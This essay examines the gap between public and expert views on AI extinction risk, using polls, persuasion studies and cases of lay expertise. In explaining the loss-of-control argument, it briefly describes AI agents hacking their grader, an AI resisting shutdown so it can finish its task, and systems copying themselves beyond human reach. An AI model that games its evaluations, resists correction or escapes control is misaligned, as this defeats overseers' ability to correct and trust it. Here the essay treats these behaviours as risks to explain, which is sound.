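
People who say AI threatens human survival may be thinking of a superintelligence that nobody can switch off, or of a dictator with killer drones. Quinnipiac tried to separate these concerns by asking which worried people more. Fifty-two percent chose people using AI to harm humanity, 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents harming it themselves, 2 percent volunteered that neither would happen, and 12 percent had no opinion.

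More than a third of Americans may fear AI acting on its own, since respondents who feared both dangers had to pick one. When CBS News asked about the dangers separately, a majority was worried about each, and more people were worried about misuse. Together, the two polls suggest that most people can imagine AI turning against them but find it easier to imagine other people doing something terrible with it.

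The reasons people give for distrusting AI support this reading. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) polled more than 10,000 Americans from April to August 2025, and two thirds did not trust AI to be safe. Their main reasons were inaccurate information, malicious use, and a lack of sufficient control and regulation. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a fact has a good reason to call it unsafe, but that reason has little to do with extinction.

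The third reason may be further from the insiders' worry than it sounds, because "control" can mean either that the government or a company keeps AI within rules or that people can still stop it. Insiders usually mean the second. The same ambiguity affects a poll that Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported for the Associated Press in October, in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Almost everyone worried about superintelligence would agree, but so would someone who only wants a human to decide about her mortgage.

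Questions that don't mention AI are a harder test of public belief. In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory asked people to list events that might cause human extinction, and only a small minority listed AI. Many more would probably list it after September 2026, but the September polls measured only whether people recognise the danger when a pollster names it, which is very different from thinking of it unprompted.

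Some experts fear misuse too, such as Guerra, the RAND biologist, who worries about people using AI to engineer pathogens. But fear of misuse and fear of losing control of AI lead people to want different policies. If the danger is terrorists or foreign armies, it makes sense to let trusted companies build the strongest models and keep everyone else away from them. This doesn't help against loss of control, because the accident would happen at the trusted company. A voter who says yes to Quinnipiac's question about human survival may thus support a policy that Hubinger or Yudkowsky would consider nearly useless against the danger they fear most.

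### Distrust as a reason for fear

Distrust of AI companies gives Americans another reason to be afraid, one that doesn't depend on any theory about superintelligence. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none. Only 3 percent trusted them a lot. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times.

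The distrust predates that September. In May, 78 percent of 2,064 adults told CBS News (2026) that AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power, and the same share said the companies wanted to replace human workers. But 71 percent also thought the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances, and 68 percent thought they were trying to make tasks easier. These respondents believe that the technology is useful and that its owners are selfish, and the two beliefs are compatible. The suspicion also extends beyond the companies that build AI. A Bentley University and Gallup poll reported by Semafor found that only 27 percent of respondents trust businesses in general to use AI responsibly.

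Experts trust companies with AI only slightly more than the public does. In Pew's surveys, 59 percent of the public and 55 percent of the experts had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

About half the respondents in Politico's poll thought that AI leaders who warn of humanity's death believe what they say, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing, according to The Express Tribune. This is surprising because people who distrust AI executives might be expected to dismiss their warnings as advertising, as Karpf half suspects they are. But distrust of the executives is compatible with belief in their warnings if people hear the warnings as an admission. A company that says its product might kill everyone, and keeps building it, gives people reason to believe in the danger and to distrust the company.

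Many laypeople fear extinction from AI for a different reason than alignment researchers do. A researcher fears it because he thinks even a careful, well-meaning company could lose control of a system more intelligent than its makers. A layperson may fear it because she thinks the companies are careless and greedy. Many insiders would accept her reason as far as it goes, but it suggests that a more honest company or a stricter regulator would solve the problem, whereas the researcher's reason implies that a well-meaning company might still fail.

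### Belief without priority

Insiders and the public differ most when they have to rank AI against other issues. The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven percent said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*), but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues.

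Jain says that a quarter of all voters thought AI likely to cause extinction but didn't rank it as an important issue, which leaves about 2 percent who did both. So roughly one in thirteen of the voters who expected extinction put AI among their top two issues, compared with one in seventeen of all voters. Rounding makes these fractions uncertain, but expecting extinction seems to have made hardly any difference to what people considered important.

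Jain's title says these voters "don't care", which is too harsh. Some probably don't believe extinction is likely in the way they believe their rent is going up, and may be expressing a general dread of AI when they tell a pollster that it is. Others may mean it but see nothing they can do. Even voters who are terrified of superintelligence can't use that fear to choose between candidates if they can't tell which one would do more about it. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either major party has an advantage in handling AI.

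The Argument's poll also came before the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, so AI may rank higher now. The October finding about human control doesn't show whether it does, because respondents could call any number of goals important. About as many said protecting workers was highly important, and most said the same of limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. Seismic's 2025 respondents had to compare AI with other problems, and they ranked it low.

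Most experts, like most of the public, don't act on their estimates of the risk. A machine-learning researcher who gives extinction a 5 percent chance and goes back to improving a model is much like a voter who thinks extinction is likely and votes based on prices. Few people in either group have reorganized their working lives around the danger, though the insiders who have are easy to mistake for the expert community as a whole.

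On the available evidence, belief is the smallest part of the gap. Most Americans accept that AI might destroy humanity, and a sizeable minority thinks it likely or nearly certain. These polls don't show whether the public's typical estimate is higher or lower than the researchers'. Alfour's claim that most laypeople have never heard of the extinction risk was doubtful when he made it, and it is harder to defend after a month in which 69 percent of Americans followed news of the companies' calls for a slowdown. The two groups differ more in their reasons, since laypeople think first of misuse and of companies they don't trust, while insiders think first of systems that escape control even when everyone means well. They differ most in how much weight they give the risk alongside other worries.

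These polls don't resolve Leicht's doubt about background knowledge. But a campaigner who only repeats that AI could kill everyone is telling most of the audience something they already accept. Explaining how that could happen without anyone intending it would be a better use of the time.

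## Whether the argument can be explained in a short time

Saying that AI might kill everyone takes a few seconds, but explaining how that could happen without anyone intending it takes longer because it requires ideas most people have never needed. If the explanation takes years of reading, Leicht is right to doubt that many voters could contribute to the discussion. But insiders could do a lot to narrow the gap by patiently explaining the argument in lectures if an hour is enough.

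### Why people who know a subject explain it badly

Inferential distance is the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener already accepts and the conclusion a speaker wants to explain. Yudkowsky described it in his October 2007 essay *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*. A hunter-gatherer who finds an oasis can tell her band about it in one sentence, because they already know what water is for. A biologist who defends evolution to a stranger by calling it the simplest explanation has skipped a step, because the stranger doesn't know why scientists value simplicity so much. The biologist then thinks the stranger is stupid, while the stranger thinks the biologist is arrogant.

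Yudkowsky thinks people expect explanations to take only a few steps because their ancestors lived in small bands where everyone had the same background knowledge. That is a guess about prehistory, but his advice doesn't depend on it. He says a speaker has to start from something the listener accepts, and that most speakers go back one step when they need to go back two or more. He also warns speakers not to hint that the audience is a dozen steps behind, because people find it condescending. Leicht's remark that "people are just not that good at it" is such a hint, if he meant the public.

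A listener who won't skip steps may simply be careful, since swindlers also claim to know things that would take too long to explain.

The curse of knowledge, the difficulty of imagining what it is like not to know something one knows, makes it hard for speakers to see how much less their listeners know. The name comes from Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber's *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989), which tested economists' assumption that well-informed people could work out how less-informed people would judge something. In the experiments, well-informed participants couldn't set aside what they knew, even when it was in their interest to do so. Market forces reduced the error by only about half. An insider who badly wants the public to understand may therefore still misjudge what people already know.

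For her 1990 doctoral dissertation at Stanford, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap out a well-known song, such as "Happy Birthday to You", while someone else tried to name it. The tappers, who could hear the tune in their heads, expected listeners to recognise about 50 percent of the songs. Listeners heard only the taps and recognised about 3 percent.

Tapping is an extreme case, because the tapper has no way to supply the missing melody. Someone explaining AI can ask the listener to repeat the argument in her own words and go back to whatever she left out. This works well in conversation, but a guest on a television programme can't do it with the viewers.

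### The argument in five steps

Specialists put the argument about loss of control in different ways, but a common version has five steps:

1. AI systems far more capable than today's may come soon.
2. Developers train these systems instead of writing them line by line, so their aims are hard to set and hard to check.
3. Many different aims would give a system a reason to resist correction.
4. A failure may be irreversible.
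5. Competition discourages developers from taking care.

Each step of the argument conflicts with something a newcomer may reasonably assume. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, collected many of these assumptions by asking Americans why they disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

Newcomers often judge future AI by the AI on their phones. One respondent thought the danger couldn't be close because Siri still got text messages wrong. Telling him that "AI will soon be smarter than us" gives him no reason to doubt his own experience, because it leaves out how quickly AI systems have improved. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) notes that they can already do well enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than a decade earlier than forecasters predicted in 2021. The short version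 also replaces "may" with "will". Someone who thinks such systems are probably decades away can still take the danger seriously, but a flat prediction may lead her to reject the whole argument because she doubts the date.

People who have used ordinary software expect a program to do what a programmer told it to, and several respondents said AI would only ever do that. This is roughly true of a payroll system, where an engineer can find the line that caused a mistake. But developers make a language model by adjusting a huge set of numbers again and again until the model does well on examples. They don't write its aims into the code, and they can't yet read those aims reliably from the numbers.

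The argument is usually shortened to "nobody understands how AI works", which sounds exaggerated because AI companies plainly understand a good deal. This version also leaves out why testing isn't enough. A system that aims to help people and one that aims for a high score can behave identically until there is a way to get the score without helping. The agents that tried to hack their grader in July 2026 are an example a newcomer can understand.

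One respondent made a better objection, that companies clearly control their systems because they have stopped them from producing illegal or sexual content. This shows that developers can shape what a system does. But a tester can see whether a reply contains sexual content, whereas an aim may have no visible effect until circumstances change. At a public event at Harvard in March 2026, Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, asked Soares whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI, since they learn from human writing and may be better at interpreting what people want. That is a serious possibility. The usual reply is that a system could know what people want without wanting it for them, as a con man does.

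The idea that a machine might resist correction makes many people think of emotions. Some of Rethink Priorities' respondents said AI had no reason to take over because it felt nothing, or that it couldn't be dangerous without being conscious. The argument doesn't depend on either. A system told to finish a company's accounts by Friday can't do so if someone switches it off on Wednesday, so it has a reason to stay on, as it would with almost any other job. The short version, "the AI will want to survive", leaves out this reasoning and seems to give the machine an instinct. It also leaves out that experts disagree about whether a system with a reason to resist would act on it, and whether developers could train it to accept correction.

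Most people would respond to a machine that resists by turning it off. One respondent admitted not fully understanding AI and asked why nobody could just shut down the computer running it. People usually can shut down today's systems. The worry is that, before anyone notices a problem, a more capable system might have copied itself to other computers or be running services people can't do without. "We couldn't turn it off" leaves out these conditions, so it sounds false to people who are used to switching computers off. It also doesn't explain why this technology might differ from earlier ones. Engineers made aeroplanes safer by studying crashes, but nobody could learn from an accident that killed everyone. This reasoning may still be wrong, because early systems might fail in small ways, as in the attack on Hugging Face, and frighten people into taking precautions.

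Competition is probably the easiest step in the argument to explain to people who already blame the danger on greed. But "the companies are racing" leaves out that good intentions can also make an executive hurry, if she thinks a careless rival will otherwise build advanced AI first.

An analogy can sometimes replace several steps of the argument. In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares humanity's future position with that of gorillas, whose survival now depends on the decisions of a more intelligent species. Nearly everyone can follow this in a few seconds, and it conveys why greater intelligence might mean power. But a sharp listener will point out that gorillas didn't design people, whereas engineers are designing AI and can choose what it does. To respond, the speaker has to explain training, which is one of the steps the analogy skipped.

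Some explanations also include unnecessary steps. A well-known thought experiment describes an AI that turns the whole planet into paperclips because someone told it to make as many as possible. It illustrates well how an aim can go wrong, but a newcomer may spend the whole conversation on why anyone would build such a machine. Stories in which the AI invents microscopic robots can sidetrack listeners in the same way. It is easier to begin with things people have already seen computers do, such as reacting quickly, storing vast amounts of information and beating the best human players at chess. From these, a listener can see how a machine might out-plan people without first having to accept science fiction.

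### Why people rejected the statement in 2023

Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 Americans online, and 342 of them disagreed with the statement. Two researchers sorted their explanations into themes, sometimes assigning several to one explanation. They didn't sort the explanations by the steps of the argument, so the last column of the table is only an approximate match.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 | Step it concerns |
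|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | None |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | The conclusion |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | Capable systems may come soon |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% | Training and aims; irreversible failure |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | None |
| AI isn't intelligent, conscious or independent enough | 5% | Capable systems; resisting correction |
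| The idea comes from science fiction | 2.9% | None |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% | Irreversible failure |

The most common objection is that other problems are more urgent. Many respondents thought this about climate change, and a person can agree with them while accepting all five steps. The statement encouraged this answer by comparing AI with nuclear war and pandemics. Among respondents younger than the median age of 30, 43.3 percent mentioned other priorities, compared with 27.8 percent of the older half. Explaining training or shutdown to these people wouldn't answer their objection. They need to hear why AI deserves attention as well as the other dangers, or why it can't wait until the others are under control.

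Timing also matters to the people who said "not yet", many of whom seemed to think that if AI can't cause extinction today, nobody needs to worry about it today. That follows only if people could solve the problem quickly once it appeared. The five-step argument doesn't address this assumption either, so a speaker would have to add that preparation might take longer than the warning allows. One respondent had a good reason for doubt, having written a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity and seen nothing of the kind happen in the 39 years since.

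Simple misunderstandings were less common than an insider might expect. At most 14.4 percent of those who disagreed cited human control, AI's insufficient intelligence or its lack of a body, and a few of them had better arguments than a simple misunderstanding. Only 2.9 percent mentioned science fiction, although insiders often worry about sounding like it.

These percentages may understate the confusion. Someone who wrote only that AI wouldn't cause extinction could have been thinking of an off switch without mentioning it. As Rethink Priorities points out, people also don't always know their real reasons, and answering one objection may leave them just as opposed. The researchers used a small sample and didn't weight it to match the population. The data are also from 2023, and "not yet" is a harder answer to give after the incidents of 2026. Even so, a speaker who assumes that everyone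 who disagrees has misunderstood the technology will probably explain the wrong thing to most of them.

### How one doubtful step changes the answer

Suppose a listener wants to estimate how likely each of the five steps is. She first has to replace "may" with "will", so that she is judging whether capable systems will arrive soon, whether their aims will be wrong, whether they will resist correction, whether people will fail to regain control, and whether competition will lead someone to release such a system anyway. If she thinks each step is 80 percent likely, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. She can therefore think each step is likely and still think the conclusion is probably false.

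A second listener agrees with the first about four of the steps but thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that the system would resist correction. His overall estimate is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 8 percent. If both say only that they doubt AI will kill everyone, a campaigner can't tell that they mostly agree with the argument, or that the second listener has one specific objection.

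It is worth asking a listener which step he doubts most. Suppose he gives four of the argument's five steps 80 percent each and the fifth, resistance to correction, 20 percent, for a total of 8 percent. If the speaker uses an hour to raise each of the first four to 90 percent, his total rises to 13 percent. If she uses it to raise the fifth to 50 percent, his total reaches about 20 percent. A conversation can do more than a standard lecture in the same time, partly because the lecture has to cover all five steps. Even his original 8 percent is higher than the 5 percent that the median AI researcher gave in 2023, so he can support precautions without agreeing with everything.

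Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also mislead. The result is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps are true, and people find this difficult. When asked whether humans could regain control, they tend to picture the world they know rather than one in which a very capable system is already resisting. Suppose two futures are equally likely, a dangerous one in which each of five steps is 95 percent likely and a safer one in which each is 65 percent likely. Each step is then 80 percent likely overall. All five are true 77 percent of the time in the dangerous future and 12 percent of the time in the safer one, an average of 44 percent. Someone who multiplied the five 80 percent figures would get 33 percent, because she would have ignored the tendency of the steps to be true together.

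The number of steps depends partly on how the argument is presented. An opponent could split each of the five steps in two, assign each of the ten a probability of 80 percent, and lower the combined probability to 11 percent without raising a new objection. A campaigner could likewise list five precautions that must all succeed for humanity to survive. If each has an 80 percent chance of success, the chance of survival is 33 percent. A long list of conditions makes almost any outcome look unlikely, so it matters which side has to provide the list.

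Not all the steps are necessary, either. Competition makes the disaster more likely, but a company with no competitors could still lose control of a system. And the second listener's 8 percent covers only this route to catastrophe. He may be far more worried that somebody will use AI to make a biological weapon.

### What happened when people heard the argument

Kestin questioned Soares on 11 March 2026 at an event that lasted about an hour. Soares summarised the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for 13 minutes. Kestin then spent 35 minutes drawing out his arguments and raising objections, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered an anonymous survey both before and after.

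The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies proceeded largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges. The median answer rose from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent, but this makes the change look larger than it was, since 61 percent of the audience gave the same answer both times. Using the midpoint of each range, Kestin and Soares calculated that the mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The effect depended a good deal on how much people had already heard or read about the subject.

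| Previous exposure to the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing about it before. Almost all the participants therefore knew something about the danger, and they had chosen to spend an evening on it. Before the talk, 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, and 96 percent did afterwards.

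Soares gave the talk and was one of the two people who reported the results, and the survey had no comparison group. People who had just listened to him may have felt some pressure to agree, even when answering anonymously. The event took place once, with one speaker, and nobody checked whether the new estimates lasted a week. Still, it is reasonable to conclude that an hour can change the minds of interested people who know little about the argument.

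The survey doesn't show that the audience understood the argument. Those who had heard a little before the talk became more confident as well as more worried, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, and Kestin and Soares take the link between the two as a sign of greater clarity. That may be right, but a fluent speaker can also leave people feeling that they understood something they couldn't explain the next day. Before the event, people's estimates were about the same however much they knew, but afterwards those who knew less gave higher estimates than those who knew more. The better-informed may have already taken Soares's arguments into account, or they may have noticed problems that the others missed.

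In December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory tested shorter explanations on 500 American and Dutch adults who hadn't come to hear about AI. Each of ten groups of 50 read one news article or watched one video. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* reports that participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 percent to 20.3 percent. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

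The Observatory also used its unprompted question, which asks people to list three events that might cause human extinction within the next hundred years, starting with the most probable. According to a later update, it counts answers such as "robots" or "computers" as AI, but not "technology". Immediately after an article or video about extinction from AI, between 26 and 64 percent of participants, depending on the item, added AI to their list or moved it higher. The average was 40 percent, so most people's answers did not move in that direction.

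In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven new items, and published the results in *AI X-Risk in the News*. Before seeing the items, 12.3 percent of participants listed AI, up from 6.9 percent in the first study. ChatGPT had become famous between the two studies. An article in The Economist led 52 percent to add AI to their lists or move it up, while two Fox News items each had that effect on about 30 percent. Participants trusted Fox less, which the Observatory suggests helps explain the difference.

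Trust can't be the whole explanation, because two TIME articles had very different effects. Yudkowsky's call for a complete shutdown raised the average estimate of extinction risk by 11 points, while a piece by Barten and Yampolskiy raised it by about 4. The Fox video raised it nearly as much as The Economist did. With only 50 people in each group, some of these differences may be due to chance.

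Longer articles tended to have more effect than shorter ones, with some exceptions, and the pattern was weaker for videos. One would expect this if the steps missing from shorter articles matter. But the articles also differed in their authors, publishers and arguments, so a better test would give people long and short versions of the same article.

The Observatory's studies have some of the same weaknesses as the Harvard survey. They had no comparison group, and people who have just watched a video about AI and extinction will have AI in mind when asked to list causes of extinction. The Observatory measured only the immediate effect, though it cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects last. It recruited participants through Prolific, a website for finding survey respondents. One reader warned that people on the site are unusually liberal and well educated, and that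 74 percent of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

These results don't contradict the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues. That test measured what would make people act, not what they believed, and a person can accept an argument but still not sign a petition.

A speaker may also need to explain what can be done about the danger. *Is Fear Productive When Communicating AI X-Risk?* summarises its author's Oxford master's dissertation, which involved 1,200 Americans. It reports that fear and a credible message mattered most for making people see a greater risk. Telling people how well regulation could work seemed to matter even more than frightening them for winning their support for it. The five-step argument doesn't mention solutions, so someone who hears only those steps may reasonably conclude that nothing can be done.

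All these studies are better evidence about persuasion than about understanding. At Harvard, people reported how likely, how certain and how important they thought the danger was. The Observatory mainly measured estimates, lists and levels of concern. Leicht doubts that non-experts know enough to contribute. Researchers could test this by asking people after a talk to explain why a well-behaved system might still have the wrong aims, or to find the flaw in a bad argument for the side they favour. Leicht's doubt would look much weaker if most of them could do so after an hour, and stronger if they had only become more frightened.

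### Whether more information brings agreement

The information deficit model is the assumption that the public disagrees with experts because it lacks information. It appeals to experts because it implies that the public most needs explanation, which is what experts do best.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues tested the deficit model on climate change in a 2012 paper in *Nature Climate Change*. They measured the scientific literacy, numeracy and cultural outlook of about 1,500 American adults and asked how serious a risk climate change was. Some participants favoured social hierarchy and individual freedom from regulation, while others favoured equality and collective action. People who knew more science were slightly less worried on average, and the two groups were furthest apart among those with the best scores. Under the deficit model, people who knew more would have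 been more worried, and the two groups would have been closer together.

Kahan's explanation is that one person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate but may have a large effect on how her friends treat her. She therefore has good reason to share her group's view, and a scientific education makes her better at defending it. But Kahan and his colleagues compared people at one moment and didn't teach anyone anything, so the results don't show that a good explanation makes disagreement worse. Knowing a lot of general science also isn't the same as knowing about the climate.

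Some evidence about AI fits the deficit model better than Kahan's results do. At Harvard, the people who had heard least changed their minds most, except for the one complete newcomer, whose single answer can't show much. The Observatory's participants mostly became more worried after a few minutes of new information. More information seems to have much less effect on people who are already well informed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gave AI experts short readings about safety. The experts liked most of them, especially an excerpt by Russell about alignment. Afterwards they were slightly more inclined to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but the change was too small to show that the readings had any effect. Months of hearing the specialists' case also failed to persuade the superforecasters.

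So a lack of information may explain why some people have never thought about extinction from AI, but it doesn't explain why well-informed people disagree about it. The model also depends on experts having an agreed answer for the public to learn. AI experts have no agreement about extinction comparable to climate scientists' agreement that people are warming the planet, so a layperson who studied the subject for a year might end up with either Yudkowsky's view or the superforecasters'.

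Kahan's warning becomes more relevant when an opinion starts to show which political side a person is on. That may be happening with AI, because the gap in concern between American liberals and conservatives has widened since 2023. Testing whether knowledge is widening it would require comparing the gap among people who know a lot about AI with the gap among those who know little. If it is wider among the well informed, another clear account of the five steps may not help much, and it will matter more whether people hear it from someone on their own side.

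## What a layperson needs to know to contribute

Whether Leicht is right to doubt that non-experts know enough depends on what they are contributing. Deciding how much danger is acceptable takes far less knowledge of machine learning than inventing a new way to test a model. Someone who forgets half of the five-step argument overnight may therefore still have something useful to say about AI.

### Six contributions

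People can judge what risks are acceptable, and for whose benefit to take them, without knowing how a language model works. Suppose a company believes that superintelligence would cure most cancers but has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. A machine-learning researcher may be better than a bus driver at judging whether the 5 percent estimate is right, but has no special authority on whether the cure is worth the risk. To judge that, the bus driver needs to know what could go wrong, roughly how likely informed people think it is, and who would gain if it went well.

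A layperson may not have to decide which experts are right about the odds. If she would accept at most one chance in a thousand (0.1 percent), the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent is too high, and so are the much higher estimates from AI researchers and safety specialists. If she would accept one chance in fifty (2 percent), she does have to choose between the experts, because some of their estimates are above that limit and some are below it.

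A voter who wants to press her representative needs to know who can act and when, but she doesn't have to explain alignment. Recognising an inadequate answer is harder. If senators offer almost any AI bill, as Leicht expects, a voter who knows only that she is worried will find it hard to object. She would do better with one good question, which she could get from a leaflet, such as whether the bill covers models that a company uses internally and never releases.

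People often know more than AI experts do about how AI affects their own work or town. A nurse, for example, knows which of the hospital software's warnings her colleagues have learned to ignore. Reports like hers are most useful when they are specific about what the software did, how often, and how staff responded. They are less reliable about causes, since a copywriter who loses her job may not know whether her employer replaced her with AI or ran short of money. Most such reports have little to do with extinction, but part of the argument about loss of control is that people may be unable to switch off a system they depend on. A manager who has had to run a ward for a day without its computers can describe what that dependence is like.

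Judging a policy proposal takes more knowledge. A citizen has to find out what the proposal forbids, who would enforce it, how a company might get round it and what it would cost. Tax inspectors and trade unionists already know a lot about how people get round rules, but most people will need someone to explain the technical parts.

Anyone who can follow the argument that AI poses an existential risk can look for a flaw in it, and training in reasoning may help more than training in programming. A statistician who has never seen a neural network could point out that multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the wrong answer when the steps tend to be true together. A lawyer might notice someone using "control" in two senses. Outsiders usually don't know the earlier debate, so they may raise an objection that specialists answered years ago. Answering it again takes a specialist only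 a few minutes, but it becomes a burden if thousands of people raise such objections at once.

Technical research needs the most background. Someone who wants to find out whether a model is concealing its aims must be able to program, understand the mathematics of training and know which experiments other people have tried. Laypeople would have to learn all this before contributing, and programmes such as MATS help people do so.

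Leicht's doubt is therefore reasonable when untrained people want to do research or draft a technical rule, but it barely applies when they want to say what risk they will accept.

### Contributory and interactional expertise

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) looked for a principled way to decide who should have a say in technical decisions that affect the public. They agreed with their fellow sociologists that officials had relied too heavily on people with formal qualifications. But they thought that sociologists, in correcting this, had blurred the line between experts and everyone else so thoroughly that no grounds remained for excluding anyone from these decisions.

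Collins and Evans base their answer on two kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss a field competently with its specialists without being able to do its work. They drew the distinction from their own careers. A sociologist who studies physicists starts out knowing almost nothing about physics. If the fieldwork goes well, she can eventually ask interesting questions and understand the answers, though she still couldn't build a gravitational-wave detector. An art critic who doesn't paint is in a similar position.

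Reading about a subject doesn't give a person either kind of expertise. *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, a later book section with the same title as the paper, lists three lower levels that Collins and Evans described in 2007: "beer-mat knowledge", the popular understanding of science, and knowledge of primary sources such as research papers. A person who has heard only that AI might kill everyone has beer-mat knowledge. Someone who has spent months reading alignment papers at home knows far more, but may not know which of those papers specialists no longer take seriously.

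Formal qualifications don't determine who is an expert. Collins and Evans count scientists outside their own speciality as members of the public, and people without certificates as experts if they have the relevant experience. They dislike the phrase "lay expertise" because it suggests that anybody might have it. In their view, people with this experience are simply experts and belong to small specialist groups.

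Collins and Evans also separate technical judgement from political rights. All citizens have a say in decisions that affect them, whatever they know about the subject. They later wrote that the theory could be used against both excessive reliance on science and unrestrained suspicion of experts. Under this theory, the bus driver needs no expertise to say which AI risks she will accept, but somebody drafting a rule about AI training needs at least to be able to talk to the people who do the training.

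Technical questions and value judgments are hard to separate completely. Even a seemingly technical question, such as how likely an existential catastrophe is, depends on whether a future in which people live comfortably but never again decide anything important counts as a catastrophe, and knowing how to train a model doesn't help answer that.

Collins and Evans also admit that they say almost nothing about which fields should count as expertise. They exclude astrology, however skilled the astrologer, because it isn't continuous with accepted science. Research on how today's models behave is clearly continuous with computer science. Claims about a superintelligence that nobody has built are less closely connected to it, and a sceptic could argue that nobody is an expert on those.

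### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. Officials found lamb there with 1,500 becquerels of radioactivity per kilogram, above the limit of 1,000. On 20 June, the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the area for three weeks.

The arithmetic behind the ban's forecast was sensible, but it assumed that the lambs had stopped eating caesium. According to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026), lambs get rid of about half their caesium every 12 days, so a lamb at 1,500 should have fallen to about 450 in three weeks. Scientists had studied caesium in clay soils, which hold it so tightly that plants can't take it up. The hills have acid, peaty soil, so the grass kept absorbing caesium and the sheep kept eating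 it. In July the government extended the ban indefinitely, and it didn't lift the last restrictions until June 2012.

*Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992) used interviews with the hill farmers to explain why they stopped believing the scientists. The farmers knew how little grass the valleys could supply, how sheep behave on unfenced hills, and how selling some lambs early helps to fatten the rest. Nobody had written this down, and each generation learned it from the last by word of mouth and working alongside them.

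Officials who lacked this knowledge gave bad advice. They told farmers to keep their lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, which one farmer said would "be reduced to a desert in days". Scientists also fenced some sheep into hillside plots, where they tried spreading bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead but later quietly abandoned the work for the reasons the farmers had given.

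Collins and Evans conclude that the farmers had contributory expertise, in some respects more than the ministry's scientists. The farmers could contribute it without studying radiation, because only one side needs to understand the other's work. Collins and Evans think the scientists should have made the effort. If specialists won't, someone who can talk to both groups should represent the people who don't speak the specialists' language. They suggest that a scientist from Greenpeace could have done this in Cumbria. On this view, insiders who complain that the public can't follow them also need to learn about other people's work. For example, an alignment researcher who wants to know whether a hospital could manage without its AI systems has to learn enough about hospitals to ask.

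The farmers could have corrected only some of the scientists' mistakes. They knew the hills, but the worst mistake was about soil chemistry. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had understood the problem and warned the government at the time. If so, the officials needed to listen to other scientists on that point.

The farmers also suspected that some of the caesium had come from Sellafield, the nuclear site on the nearby coast. Scientists told them that the mixture of isotopes clearly showed it came from Chernobyl, and only later admitted that about half of it had come from other sources, including a 1957 fire at the site. The farmers' suspicion came more from memories of official secrecy than from physics, but it was partly right. They had also asked for measurements taken on the hilltops before Chernobyl. This was an excellent scientific question that took no scientific training to ask,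 but the ministry never produced the measurements.

### The AIDS activists

AIDS activists in the United States went further than the farmers because they learned the researchers' technical language. *Impure Science* (Epstein, 1996) begins with a protest at Harvard Medical School in the autumn of 1988, where members of the group ACT UP gave students a mock course outline. In it, they asked whether the people in Harvard's drug trials were genuine volunteers and why AZT, a toxic drug that was not a cure, took up 90 percent of all research. Epstein points out that they objected to a particular way of doing medical science, not to medical science itself, and that their objections reflected a close interest in how clinical trials worked.

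Patients knew things about those trials that a statistician might miss. A dying man who suspects he has been given a placebo has every reason to get a real drug somewhere else. If enough patients do this, the comparison between the drug and the placebo becomes meaningless, however carefully the researchers planned it. As with fencing in hill sheep, the experiment fails because its designers have misjudged how the subjects live.

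But experience of the illness wasn't enough to redesign a trial. AIDS activists went to scientific conferences, read trial plans and questioned sympathetic doctors until they could argue about the details. Collins and Evans mention that these activists found they had to learn the language of science to represent their community. Epstein argues in *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995) that they became credible participants in research and changed how researchers produced knowledge. According to *AIDS and Objectivity*, a review of Epstein's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the conflicts over AZT also fundamentally transformed the US Food and Drug Administration.

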